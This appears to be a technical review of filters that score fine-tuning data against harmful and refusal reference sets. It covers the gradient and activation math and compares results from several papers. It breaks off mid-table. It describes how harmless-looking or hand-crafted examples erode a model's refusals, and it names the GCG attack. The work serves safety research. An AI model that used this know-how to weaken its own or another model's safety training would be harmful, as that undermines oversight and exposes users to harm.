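# How the choice of harmful and safe reference examples affects safety filters for fine-tuning data

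## How reference examples become a filter score

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to suit it to a particular job. Each example pairs a prompt with the response the model should learn to give. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken those refusals. A safety filter scores the examples before fine-tuning and removes the ones most likely to weaken refusals.

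The filters in this report score each candidate example (a prompt and its response in the fine-tuning data) by comparing it with a reference set, which many papers call an anchor set. The reference set is a small collection of examples that the developer already knows to be harmful or safe. The filters compare the parameter changes or internal activations that examples produce in the model. Changing the reference set can therefore change a candidate's score.

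### Why content filters miss the damage

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. Both models became less safe, though the decline was smaller than after training on explicitly harmful data. The paper suggests that the model may forget part of its earlier safety training, or that helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict. Later work treats the effect as established, and *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) notes in its review of earlier experiments that the choice of harmless examples also matters.

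*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) compared the activations of Llama3-8B-Instruct before and after fine-tuning on harmless data. Harmful and harmless requests remained clearly separable after fine-tuning, but the model's activations shifted along another direction, the one that separates compliant answers from refusals. This suggests that fine-tuning makes the model more likely to comply in general, even when the data contains nothing harmful.

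Some harmless examples weaken a model's safety much more than others. A safety-degrading example is a candidate that looks harmless but makes the model more willing to answer harmful requests after training. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) found that many of the examples their filter ranked highest asked for lists, such as "Generate a list of 5 ways to motivate yourself," or simple sums. They tested the list format separately by rewriting the responses to 100 random Alpaca examples as lists and training Llama-2-7B-Chat on each version. The usual measure of safety after training is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing, as judged by a stated method. The ASR was 13.0% after training on the original responses and 55.5% after training on the lists.

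Content filters catch little in data of this kind because, as Li, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, toxicity filters such as Llama Guard, MD-Judge and the OpenAI Moderation API are designed to flag clearly harmful text. Qi and colleagues had already shown that an attacker could exploit this. They wrote ten examples by hand, none of them explicitly toxic, that trained a model to put obedience first. After this training, both models they tested would carry out almost any harmful instruction.

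Content scores still carry some information. Zhang and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to rank Dolly examples by their probability of being unsafe, then trained Llama3-8B-Instruct on the top 1,000. The attack success rate (ASR) on DirectHarm4, a benchmark of harmful requests, was 82.50%, compared with 37.00% after training on 1,000 random examples. But training on the 1,000 examples with the lowest probability of being unsafe also gave a much higher ASR than random examples did, at 66.75%.

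*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade the text of every example in Tulu 3, a public training mixture of 939,343 examples. It removed the worst-scoring 20% and trained a Qwen 3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on the rest. The trained model's attack success rate (ASR) was 47.3% under GCG, an automated attack that appends an optimised string of characters to each harmful request, compared with 47.7% without filtering.

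### From reference examples to a cut

Filters that use a model's internals follow the same steps. The developer first chooses the reference examples. A harmful reference set pairs harmful requests with answers that comply, and a safe reference set pairs requests, usually the same ones, with refusals or other safe answers. The filter runs every reference example and every candidate fine-tuning example through the model and records a feature for each, which is a vector computed from the model's internals. It averages the features within each reference set, scores each candidate by its similarity to the averages, and sorts the candidates by score. The developer then picks a cut-off and removes every candidate that scores above it.

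Averaging the reference examples mainly saves computation, because the filter then compares each candidate with only one or two vectors instead of with every example. Reddy and colleagues, who had 43,469 harmful reference examples, compared candidates with the centres of several clusters as a compromise. The share of candidates removed also varies, but 20% is common.

Apart from the model itself, only the reference set gives this pipeline a notion of harm, because the later steps are arithmetic.

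### The gradient score

A gradient feature describes an example by the parameter change that training on it would cause. Measuring influence this way goes back to TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020). TracIn traces how the loss on a test example changes whenever the model trains on a given training example. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) adapted TracIn to choose instruction data, and He and colleagues simplified that version for safety.

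The derivation takes three lines. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters and $\ell(z;\theta)$ for the loss on an example $z$, a number that falls as the model assigns more probability to the response in $z$. The gradient $\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$ gives the slope of that loss with respect to each parameter. One step of gradient descent on $z$, with learning rate $\eta$, moves the parameters to

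$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta).$$

Now take another example $z'$, such as a harmful request with a compliant answer. If the step is small, the loss on $z'$ changes almost linearly, and the first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$\ell(z';\theta') \approx \ell(z';\theta) + \langle \nabla\ell(z';\theta),\, \theta'-\theta\rangle.$$

Putting the first line into the second and rearranging gives

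$$\ell(z';\theta) - \ell(z';\theta') \approx \eta\,\langle \nabla\ell(z;\theta),\, \nabla\ell(z';\theta)\rangle.$$

The left side is the amount by which one training step on $z$ lowers the loss on $z'$, which is about the learning rate times the inner product of the two gradients. The step makes the answer in $z'$ more probable if the inner product is positive and less probable if it is negative. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the same sign rule. So if $z'$ is a compliant answer to a harmful request, training on a harmless-looking candidate with a large positive product pushes the model towards giving that answer. The filter uses the gradient $g(z)=\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$ as its feature. The parameters actually move in the direction of $-g(z)$, but the minus sign applies to both vectors and cancels in the product.

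This estimate covers a single training step. TracIn adds up the products over several saved checkpoints. Xia and colleagues do the same over epochs (full passes through the data), and they replace the candidate's plain gradient with the update that Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, would make. He and colleagues dropped both refinements and measured influence only at the start of training. When they trained on the examples their method had picked from a set of maths problems, the damage was much smaller with a batch size of 50 than with 10 or 20, which suggests the limits of this simpler estimate. In a large batch the update averages many examples, so the one-example calculation describes it less well.

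The formula predicts the loss on a few reference answers, but developers care about ASR, which measures whether the model refuses hundreds of other requests. He et al. acknowledge that lowering the loss need not raise ASR, and give this as a reason for adding safe examples to the comparison.

Raw inner products also favour short responses. The gradient of a response is the average of the gradients of its tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), and Xia et al. found that the magnitude of this average shrinks as the response gets longer. Short responses therefore get large products whatever the direction of their gradients, and selecting data by those products led to markedly worse models. The remedy is to normalise each gradient, dividing it by its own magnitude so that only direction counts. The inner product of two normalised gradients is their cosine similarity, which runs from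 −1 to 1. He et al. found the same bias towards short sequences and also normalised the gradients. A normalised score no longer estimates how far the loss will fall, but a filter that only ranks candidates doesn't need that estimate.

### The representation score

A representation feature is the model's internal activation vector for an example at a chosen layer and token. If $h(z)$ is that vector, the similarity between a candidate $z$ and a reference example $z'$ is

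$$\cos(h(z),h(z')) = \frac{\langle h(z),h(z')\rangle}{\lVert h(z)\rVert\,\lVert h(z')\rVert}.$$

Methods differ in which layer and tokens they use. He and colleagues used the final hidden state at the last token of the response. For this feature, they skipped the averaging step and selected the most similar candidates for each harmful reference example separately. Zhang and colleagues averaged the activations over all response tokens, at a layer they chose using a separate score.

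He and colleagues hypothesize that examples close to harmful ones in activation space will push the parameters along similar paths, but no Taylor expansion links this similarity to the effect of training. The advantage of using activations is speed, since reading them needs only a forward pass and no gradient. Li and colleagues timed their representation filter on Alpaca with Llama 3.1 at half an hour on one graphics processor. The gradient calculation for the filter of He and colleagues took three hours on four processors.

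### One-sided and two-sided scores

Let $f(z)$ be a candidate's feature of either kind, and let $f_{\text{harm}}$ and $f_{\text{safe}}$ be the averages over the harmful and safe reference sets. The one-sided score is similarity to the harmful reference set alone:

$$S_1(z) = \text{sim}(f(z), f_{\text{harm}}).$$

The two-sided score subtracts similarity to the safe reference set:

$$S_2(z) = \text{sim}(f(z), f_{\text{harm}}) - \text{sim}(f(z), f_{\text{safe}}).$$

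In both cases, the filter marks high-scoring candidates for removal. With inner products, the two-sided score simplifies to $\langle f(z),\, f_{\text{harm}}-f_{\text{safe}}\rangle$, so the filter ranks candidates along the direction from the average refusal to the average compliant answer. The refusals affect that direction as much as the harmful answers do. He et al. and Li et al. both obtained more reliable rankings with the two-sided score.

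A small invented example shows why the choice of reference vector matters. Three candidates have two-dimensional feature vectors of length 1, the harmful reference vector is (0.8, 0.6), and the filter removes the candidate with the highest score.

| Candidate | Feature | One-sided score | Two-sided, safe vector (0, 1) | Two-sided, safe vector (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.80 | **0.80** | −0.20 |
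| B | (0.6, 0.8) | **0.96** | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0.60 | −0.40 | **0.60** |

With the harmful vector alone, B scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 and the filter removes it. If the safe vector is (0, 1), B has a similarity of 0.8 to it, so B's score falls to 0.16, while A has a similarity of 0 and now scores highest. If the safe vector is (1, 0), the filter removes C. Only the safe vector differs across the three columns. Changing the harmful vector can also change which candidate the filter removes. With a harmful vector of (1, 0) and no safe set, A's one-sided score would be 1 and the filter would remove A.

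Real features have thousands of dimensions, and the similarities are much smaller. He et al. measured average cosine similarities to harmful gradients of 0.05 for list examples, 0.01 for grade-school maths problems and about −0.04 for random selections. Because these averages are so close, a modest change in the reference direction could reorder many candidates, though we can't tell from the averages how often that happens.

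### Two set-ups

He and colleagues introduced the two-sided gradient score, which later papers use as a baseline, often under the name Bi-Anchoring. Their main model was Llama-2-7B-Chat, which answered none of the harmful test requests before fine-tuning. They took candidates from Alpaca and Dolly after removing malicious prompts, explicitly harmful text and refusals by keyword. The harmful reference set was by default 10 random examples from the "illegal activities" category of Pure-Bad, a collection of 100 harmful requests with compliant answers from earlier work by Qi and colleagues. The safe reference set paired the same 10 requests with safe replies from an aligned model, some near-identical stock refusals and others more varied explanations.

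The team computed gradients from the loss on only the first 10 response tokens, reasoning that the opening words usually show whether a model is refusing. The filter selected 100 candidates. The team trained the model on these, tested it on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test collection, and repeated each run with five random seeds.

Li and colleagues built Layer-Aware Representation Filtering (LARF), a two-sided filter that uses activations from a safety-sensitive layer. To find that layer, they first used an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 to generate harmless prompts that an over-cautious model tends to refuse because a verb sounds dangerous, as in "kill time." They removed any that were plainly harmful, which left 110. They then scaled the weights of one layer at a time up and down by 10% and 20% and counted the refusals. Scaling changed the count most at layer 13 in Llama3-8B-Instruct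 and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, and at layer 18 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

At that layer, LARF records each example's activation at the end-of-text marker and averages these activations separately over the unsafe and the safe reference examples. It scores each candidate by its cosine similarity to the unsafe mean minus its cosine similarity to the safe mean. The reference examples use 100 requests, five from each of 20 harm categories in an existing safety dataset, and pair each request with both a harmful completion and a refusal. Li and colleagues list as a limitation that the filter's effectiveness depends on the quality and composition of this set, and they leave the search for a better one to future work.

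The two teams also judged answers differently, which affects any comparison of their ASR figures. He and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a success. They also reported a cruder figure, the share of answers without refusal keywords. For models fine-tuned on the 100 Alpaca examples that their representation method selected, the GPT-3.5 ratings gave 71.0% and the keyword check gave 94.6%. Li and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 as the judge in most experiments and GPT-4o in the rest.

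### Selection tests and removal tests

A selection test trains a model on the examples that a filter ranks as most dangerous and checks whether safety falls. A removal test deletes those examples, trains on the rest and checks whether the model keeps more of its safety. He and colleagues ran only selection tests, while Li and colleagues ran both. Li and colleagues' selection tests used the 1,000 highest-ranked examples from Alpaca and Dolly, and their removal tests deleted the top 2,000 out of 10,000 examples of code, medical questions or mathematics.

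The removal test is closer to how a developer would use a filter, and it is harder to pass. A filter can pass a selection test if the examples it ranks highest are damaging as a group. In a removal test, the other 80% of the data remains, and it can still cause most of the damage if the damage is spread widely across the dataset. In experiments by He and colleagues, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on even 100 random Alpaca examples raised its attack success rate (ASR) from 0% to 13.0%.

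The figures from Li and colleagues fit this reasoning. For Llama3 on DirectHarm4, training on the selected Alpaca examples gave an ASR of 52.00%, compared with 25.00% for a random selection. Removing the top-ranked examples from the code data gave an ASR of 22.00%, compared with 28.00% for the random baseline. The two tests used different data, judges and sets of trained weights, so the gaps of 27 and 6 points are not directly comparable.

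Success in the first kind of test does not guarantee success in the second. Zhang and colleagues used He and colleagues' score to remove 20% of a 10,000-example sample of Alpaca, and the ASR of Llama3.1 on DirectHarm4 fell from 61.75% to 52.00%. Their results table calls for some caution because it repeats some identical figures under different models. Reddy and colleagues found little or no benefit when they removed 20% of Tulu 3 using the same two-sided score. Under the GCG attack, ASR went from 47.7% without filtering to 46.3% with it for Qwen 3 1.7B, from 38.0% to 35.3% for Llama 3.2 1B, and from 48.3% to 49.0% for Olmo 2 1B. The standard errors on the filtered models are one to three points, so none of these differences is clear. Reddy and colleagues also replaced the 10 "illegal activities" examples with reference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a large collection of safe and unsafe answers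 to the same prompts. This change may explain the weak result, but so may the different models, data and attack.

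## The safe examples and what the contrast measures

He et al. and Li et al. use the same requests in their safe and harmful sets. Subtracting one set from the other therefore removes much of what depends on the request, such as its topic, and leaves mainly the difference between the responses.

### What pairing cancels

As a simplification, suppose that an example's feature is a sum of parts. For a request $x$ and a response $y$, write

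$$f(x,y) = c + t(x) + r(y) + e(x,y).$$

Here $c$ is common to all the reference examples, $t(x)$ depends only on the request, $r(y)$ depends only on the response, and $e(x,y)$ covers whatever depends on the combination. Averaging over the harmful reference set gives $c + \bar t + \bar r_{\text{harm}} + \bar e_{\text{harm}}$. Averaging over the refusals gives $c + \bar t + \bar r_{\text{safe}} + \bar e_{\text{safe}}$, with the same $\bar t$ because the requests are the same. The difference is

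$$f_{\text{harm}} - f_{\text{safe}} = (\bar r_{\text{harm}} - \bar r_{\text{safe}}) + (\bar e_{\text{harm}} - \bar e_{\text{safe}}).$$

If the safe set used other requests, the difference would also contain $\bar t_{\text{harm}} - \bar t_{\text{safe}}$, and the score would partly measure topic.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. The first coordinate of each feature represents everything the two reference sets share, and the second represents the type of response. The harmful average is (3, 1) and the refusal average is (3, −1). The first candidate, (4, 0), has a large shared component and leans towards neither type of response. The second, (1, 1), has a small shared component but resembles the compliant answers. Their inner products with the harmful average are 12 and 4, so a one-sided score ranks the first candidate higher. The harmful average minus the refusal average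 is (0, 2), so the two-sided scores are 0 and 2, and the second candidate ranks higher.

For gradients, part of the calculation is exact. A model's output layer turns an activation vector $h$ into a vector $p$ of probabilities for the next token. The gradient of the loss on a token $y$ with respect to that layer's weights is $(p - e_y)h^\top$, where $e_y$ has a 1 in the position for $y$ and 0 everywhere else. Before the first response token, the model has processed only the request, so the harmful answer and the refusal have the same $p$ and the same $h$. If the harmful answer opens with token $a$ and the refusal opens with token $b$, the difference between their gradients is

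$$(p - e_a)h^\top - (p - e_b)h^\top = (e_b - e_a)h^\top.$$

The probabilities cancel, but $h$ remains as a multiplier, so the request keeps some influence. For a candidate with opening token $y_z$, activation $h_z$ and probabilities $p_z$, the inner product with this difference is

$$\langle h_z, h\rangle\,\big(\mathbf 1[y_z = a] - \mathbf 1[y_z = b] + p_z(b) - p_z(a)\big),$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. When $\langle h_z, h\rangle$ is positive, opening with the same token as the compliant answer raises a candidate's score, and opening with the refusal's token lowers it.

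The cancellation is less complete in practice. After the first token, the two responses have different preceding text, so their probabilities and activations differ too. Normalising the gradients also leaves some of the shared part uncancelled, because an aligned model already assigns the refusal a high probability, which makes the refusal's gradient much smaller. LARF subtracts two cosine similarities, each divided by the magnitude of its own average, so the shared part cancels fully only if those magnitudes are equal.

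### What survives the subtraction

Besides compliance, compliant answers and refusals also differ in length, format and opening words. A refusal is often short prose that opens with an apology or "I cannot," while a compliant answer to a "how to" request may have several numbered steps. These differences all belong to $r(y)$ in the sum above, so pairing does not cancel them.

The examples selected by He and colleagues' gradient score are consistent with this. With "illegal activities" references, 45 of the top 100 Alpaca prompts asked for a list, and about half of the top Dolly examples had answers that opened in list format. He and colleagues suggest that training on such data may shift the model's opening words from "I'm sorry, but..." to "1. The first step is...". If they are right, it is useful that the score selects lists, and their experiment with rewritten responses showed that list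 format alone damages safety. But the subtraction would also preserve any irrelevant difference in style between the reference sets. Matching the two sets for length and layout would help to separate relevant differences from irrelevant ones. He and colleagues instead used an aligned model's own refusals as the safe examples.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with activations. In all three models they tested, the 1,000 Dolly examples that their filter, DataShield, ranked most dangerous had much longer responses than the 1,000 it ranked safest. Brainstorming and open-ended questions were more common among the dangerous examples, while the safe ones were mostly classification, information extraction and questions about a supplied passage. The researchers suggest that open-ended answers do more to increase compliance, but their reference answers may also differ from the refusals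 in length and openness, which would produce the same ranking. In either case, filtering out the examples ranked most dangerous removes the long, open-ended answers that many developers want their models to learn.

### Rankings with and without refusals

He et al. tested the refusals directly. They ranked Alpaca and Dolly with the one-sided and the two-sided gradient scores, then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 highest-ranked and the 100 lowest-ranked examples from each ranking. If a ranking is useful, training on its highest-ranked examples should give a high ASR and training on its lowest-ranked examples a low one. The table shows the mean ASR over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

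| Candidates | Score | Top 100 | Bottom 100 | Random 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | One-sided | 46.6% (17.2) | 53.1% (10.5) | 13.0% (8.6) |
| Alpaca | Two-sided | 66.5% (5.5) | 3.8% (1.3) | 13.0% (8.6) |
| Dolly | One-sided | 4.9% (1.2) | 47.9% (16.1) | 8.2% (5.0) |
| Dolly | Two-sided | 53.3% (17.4) | 17.5% (12.0) | 8.2% (5.0) |

On Alpaca, the examples at both ends of the one-sided ranking were far more damaging than random examples. On Dolly, the one-sided ranking was reversed, so a developer who removed the top-ranked examples would have deleted some of the least damaging data and kept some of the most damaging. He et al. suspect that the one-sided score misses some confounding factor. The shared component in the sum above is one candidate, because an example can get a low one-sided score just by being unlike the reference examples in topic or form.

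Adding the refusals corrected the order on both datasets, but only partly on Dolly, where the bottom 100 examples still gave a higher average ASR than random examples (17.5% against 8.2%). The spread between runs is wide enough that this difference could be chance.

The paper describes its one-sided rule in two ways. In the methods section, the rule picks the candidates most similar to each harmful reference example separately. In the results section, it ranks candidates by their inner product with the average harmful gradient. The average fits the experiment better, since finding a bottom 100 requires a single score for each candidate. If He and colleagues used the separate comparisons instead, the two-sided version both added refusals and switched to averaging the references.

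Another of their results may have the same cause. Their activation score, which uses no refusals, ranked data from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, in the wrong order. The top 100 examples gave an ASR of 18.3% and the bottom 100 gave 47.3%. The two-sided gradient score ranked the same data correctly, with 53.4% for the top 100, 41.0% for a random selection and 19.4% for the bottom 100. He and colleagues attribute the failure to the use of activations, which they say do not correlate with parameter updates. The lack of a safe reference set could also explain it, since the two methods differ in both respects. On Alpaca, however, the one-sided activation score found the most damaging examples of any method in the paper.

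Li and colleagues isolated the effect of the refusals when the features are activations. They kept LARF's layer and features, removed similarity to the refusals from the score, and trained Llama3-8B-Instruct on the top and bottom 1,000 Alpaca examples. On all three of their harmful-request benchmarks, the top 1,000 did less damage than the top 1,000 under the two-sided score, and the bottom 1,000 did significantly more than the bottom 1,000 under that score. Including refusals therefore improved the ranking with both kinds of feature, although both comparisons are selection tests.

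### Stock refusals and varied refusals

A safe reference set can contain ten near-copies of one refusal or ten different explanations for declining. The algebra suggests that this should matter, because averaging varied refusals dilutes their individual wording and keeps what they have in common, while averaging near-identical ones keeps the wording too. The effect could be especially strong in He and colleagues' method, which uses only the first 10 tokens of each response. Most of their stock refusals began "I cannot fulfill your request, I'm just an AI assistant," which takes up most or all of those tokens.

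He and colleagues compared the two kinds of refusal in one experiment, with hate-speech requests as references and Llama-2-7B-Chat as the model. With stock refusals, training on the top 100 examples gave an ASR of 34.8%, and training on the bottom 100 gave 6.7%. Varied refusals gave 24.1% and 6.9%. Combining the two gave 40.2% and 11.1%. They conclude that the combined set makes the ranking more useful and reliable.

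The figures are too noisy to support that conclusion. Over five runs, the standard deviations for the top 100 were 19.8 points with stock refusals, 18.4 with varied ones and 12.2 with both. If the runs are independent, the gap of about 11 points between stock and varied refusals has a standard error of about 12, and the largest gap, 16 points between the varied and combined sets, is only 1.6 standard errors. The combined set also had the highest ASR at the bottom of the ranking, where lower is better. The gap between top and bottom was 29 points with the combined set and 28 with stock refusals alone.

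The five runs repeated the fine-tuning with different random seeds, so they do not show how results would change with another set of stock or varied refusals. The combined set also contains more examples than either of its parts, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of variety from the effect of having more examples. The experiment gives no reason to avoid stock refusals, and a developer who can easily produce both kinds risks little by including both.

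### Harmfulness and compliance

If the safe set contains different requests from the harmful set, the same subtraction can measure the harmfulness of the requests instead of the model's compliance. Zhang and colleagues computed a direction for each in the activations of Llama3-8B-Instruct, using 100 harmful requests from Pure-Bad and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the model's activations for harmless and harmful requests, measured at the last token of the request. The compliance direction is the average activation for compliant answers minus the average for refusals to the same requests. In the middle layers, the two directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity close to 0.

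Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model detects harmfulness and controls compliance through two independent processes. Near-perpendicular directions are weak evidence for this, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. In a more informative test, they paired both harmful and harmless requests with both compliant answers and refusals. The compliance direction separated compliant answers from refusals whether or not the request was harmful.

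These results favour refusals over harmless conversations as the safe reference set. A safe set of harmless requests with helpful answers would make the filter detect harmful content, which safety-degrading examples contain little of. Refusals to the same harmful requests make it detect compliance, which Zhang and colleagues found increases after fine-tuning on harmless data.

DataShield applies the same idea to the candidates. For a request $x$ with a training response $y$, its score is

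$$\langle h(x,y) - h(x,y_0),\, v\rangle,$$

where $y_0$ is the response that the model would have given before fine-tuning, $h$ is the average activation over the response tokens and $v$ is the compliance direction scaled to length 1. Subtracting the model's own response removes much of what the candidate's request contributes, just as pairing does for the reference examples. The score is high when the training response is more compliant than the model's usual one.

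Generating a response to every request would be slow, so Zhang and colleagues use the activation at the last token of the request in place of $h(x,y_0)$. They checked this shortcut on seven datasets with compliant and refusing responses by comparing average scores with GPT-4's ratings of compliance. The correlation was above 0.9 for all three models. Because the check compares clear acceptances with clear refusals, it does not show how well the shortcut ranks ordinary answers that all comply.

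The reference pairs also determine which layer DataShield uses. It chooses the layer where the difference between compliant answers and refusals accounts for the largest share of the variation along the compliance direction. A different set of pairs could therefore change both the direction and the layer.

Zhang and colleagues ran selection tests on DataShield, LARF and the two-sided gradient score, which all contrast harmful answers with refusals. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on DirectHarm4 after training on the top or bottom 1,000 Dolly examples.

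| Model | Random | Gradient, top / bottom | LARF, top / bottom | DataShield, top / bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 37.00% | 79.25% / 55.50% | 81.50% / 9.50% | 91.00% / 2.00% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 21.50% | 75.75% / 31.50% | 82.75% / 5.50% | 84.75% / 3.25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.75% | 72.50% / 46.50% | 76.00% / 19.25% | 83.50% / 10.20% |

For all three models, the examples with the lowest gradient scores were more damaging than random data. He and colleagues' Dolly results showed the same pattern, so adding refusals does not guarantee that low-scoring examples are safe. Zhang and colleagues argue that the gradient score misses damage because it covers only the first 10 tokens of a response. He and colleagues found that using 10 tokens worked better than using 5, with a top-100 ASR of 54.8% versus 44.8%, but they give no figures for more than 10.

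DataShield also did best in the removal tests. Removing 20% of Alpaca by the two-sided gradient score lowered the ASR of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 61.75% to 52.00%, while LARF lowered it to 39.50% and DataShield to 32.50%. On Dolly, ASR was 80.50% without filtering, 71.50% with the gradient score, 50.25% with LARF and 47.00% with DataShield. The model's ASR before fine-tuning was 11.00%, so much of the increase remained even with the best filter.

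DataShield's lead over LARF cannot be attributed to its reference pairs, because the two filters use different tokens and layers, and only DataShield subtracts the model's own response. Zhang and colleagues used the same 100 Pure-Bad pairs throughout and did not test other harmful answers or refusals.

### A fixed reply in place of the response

Li et al. and Zhang et al. both adapted GradSafe, a detector of unsafe prompts, as a baseline. GradSafe replaces each candidate's actual response with the word "Sure," computes the gradient for that reply on safety-related parameters, and compares it with gradients from unsafe prompts.

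Pairing every request with the same word holds $r(y)$ constant, so only $t(x)$ varies, the reverse of what paired refusals do. Two examples with the same request therefore receive the same score, even if one response complies and the other refuses. GradSafe would also give the same score to both versions of each of He and colleagues' 100 Alpaca examples, although the versions rewritten as lists did far more damage.

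The adapted detector did poorly on Alpaca. Li and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on the detector's top 1,000 examples and measured an ASR of 7.50% on DirectHarm4, compared with 22.50% for random examples. In Zhang and colleagues' version of the experiment, the top 1,000 gave 9.00% and the bottom 1,000 gave 43.00%, so the ranking was again reversed.

On Dolly, however, Li and colleagues found that GradSafe's top examples raised the ASR of Llama3-8B-Instruct to 75.00%, compared with 55.25% for random examples. Requests may be more informative in Dolly because the kind of request partly determines the kind of answer. A brainstorming prompt usually gets a long, open-ended response, and Zhang and colleagues found such examples near the top of DataShield's ranking too.

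### What a one-sided filter removes

A one-sided filter may delete the refusals that help keep a model safe. An example in which the model refuses a harmful request contains the same kind of request as the harmful reference examples, so it can score as dangerous unless the filter subtracts that shared part.

SafeTulu is a large test case for filtering without a safe set. Reddy and colleagues made it by removing from Tulu 3 the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers. The share removed varied widely across the parts of Tulu 3. The table compares their filter with the language-model judge, which graded the text of each example and removed the same overall share.

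| Part of Tulu 3 | Content | Removed by gradient filter | Removed by text judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Harmful and harmless requests with safe responses | 41.0% | 44.3% |
| WildJailbreak | Adversarial requests with safe responses | 39.4% | 32.8% |
| No Robots | Instructions and answers written by people | 31.9% | 20.2% |
| OpenMathInstruct 2 (GSM8K) | Grade-school maths problems | 19.4% | 15.6% |
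| WildChat | Conversations with real users | 18.7% | 28.2% |
| Aya | Multilingual instructions | 11.7% | 19.2% |
| PersonaHub | Synthetic tasks, including code and maths | 9.2% | 15.5% |
| NuminaMath | Maths solved with Python | 7.9% | 15.4% |

The gradient filter removed about two in five examples from the two safety collections, twice its overall rate. In one removed WildJailbreak example that Reddy and colleagues print, the model answers a request for illegal pornography with only "I'm sorry, but I can't fulfill this request." In another, which the filter kept, the model declines to help with dogfighting and suggests legal activities with dogs. The removed WildJailbreak examples were 21% shorter than the retained ones, so the filter may have tended to keep longer refusals. But Reddy and colleagues do not count how many of the removed examples are refusals, and two examples are too few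 to establish a pattern.

The text judge removed a larger share of WildGuardMix than one-sided gradients did, so high removal rates in these collections are not unique to one-sided gradients. The judge graded the request and response together, which meant a harmful request could count against an example even when the answer was safe.

Language may have affected the one-sided score in the same way as topic. In both WildChat and Aya, the filter removed English examples more often than examples in other major languages. Reddy and colleagues call this notable because other researchers have often found that training on non-English data weakens safety, and they suggest that the cleanness of Tulu 3 may explain it. A simpler possible explanation is that the harmful reference answers were in English, and a one-sided score has no second set to cancel the shared language. A score that subtracted English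 refusals would test this directly.

Length does not explain what the filter removed. The removed examples were clearly shorter in 6 of the 11 largest parts of Tulu 3, but in WildChat they were 11% longer. Reddy and colleagues found that direct answers, such as simple coding tasks and plain arithmetic, were over-represented among the removed examples. They suggest that such data may reinforce immediate compliance, but stress that they have only correlations.

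Despite the loss of safety examples, SafeTulu made models safer, reducing the success rate of the GCG attack on Qwen 3 1.7B from 47.7% to 37.0%. The models also did not clearly become less inclined to refuse in general. On ORBench, which measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, the rate went from 65.3% to 65.1% for Qwen, from 70.9% to 67.1% for Llama and from 49.5% to 51.1% for Olmo. The largest change, for Llama, is only about 1.2 standard errors.

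Safety may have improved despite the lost refusals because the remaining 60% of the safety collections was enough to maintain refusals, because the short refusals taught the model little, or because the benefit of removing other data outweighed the loss. Reddy and colleagues' two-sided baseline performed worse than SafeTulu, but this result does not show which explanation is right. The baseline compared candidates with single averages, while the SafeTulu filter used several cluster centres, so the refusals were not the only difference. The missing experiment is to rerun the SafeTulu filter with the same clusters and a paired safe set, and count the refusals that each version removes.

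### Safe examples that are not refusals

All the safe sets described so far consist wholly or mainly of refusals. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) uses ordinary examples of the task instead. Its method, Safety Optimal Transport (SOT), gives each candidate a weight and adjusts the weights until the weighted dataset is close to a safe reference set and far from a harmful one. It measures distance by optimal transport, the lowest total cost of turning one collection of points into another, where the cost depends on the cosine similarity between activations. If $P(w)$ is the weighted training data, $Q$ the safe set and $M$ the harmful set, SOT minimises

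$$(1-\lambda)\,\text{OT}(P(w),Q) - \lambda\,\text{OT}(P(w),M).$$

The first term pulls the data towards the safe examples and the second pushes it away from the harmful ones, with $\lambda = 0.5$ by default. SOT then keeps the 80% of candidates with the largest weights and gives the higher-weighted ones more influence during training.

The main ablation used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 5,000 examples, mostly from the instruction dataset SlimOrca. The safe set held 50 examples from the same task, and the harmful set held 5,000 from BeaverTails, a collection of requests with answers labelled safe or unsafe. After training, a language-model judge flagged 42.6% of the model's responses to red-team requests as harmful when the data was unfiltered, and 36.0% when it was randomly selected. Using only the push gave 44.1%, using only the pull gave 22.4%, and using both gave 19.7%. The paper reports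 single figures without error bars, so the small gap between the pull alone and the full method is uncertain. It is much clearer that the push alone failed, which parallels the weakness of scores that use only harmful examples.

However, the evidence for harmless-looking data is indirect. One tenth of the training examples came from a collection of red-team attempts, so SOT could do well by finding openly harmful content. SOT also reweights the examples it keeps, which the other filters do not.

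Changing the source of the safe examples had the largest effect. When safe answers from BeaverTails replaced the 50 task examples, the share of harmful responses rose to 54.3%, higher than with no filtering. The reason may be, as the algebra of pairing suggests, that two reference sets drawn from BeaverTails contain similar requests and so differ less in topic. Topic is a strong signal when some of the training data is openly harmful. Safety-degrading examples have harmless requests and lack that signal, so this result does not show that refusals are a poor reference for finding them.

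## How many reference examples are enough

The filters described so far use anything from 10 harmful reference answers to more than 40,000.

| Filter | Harmful examples | Safe examples |
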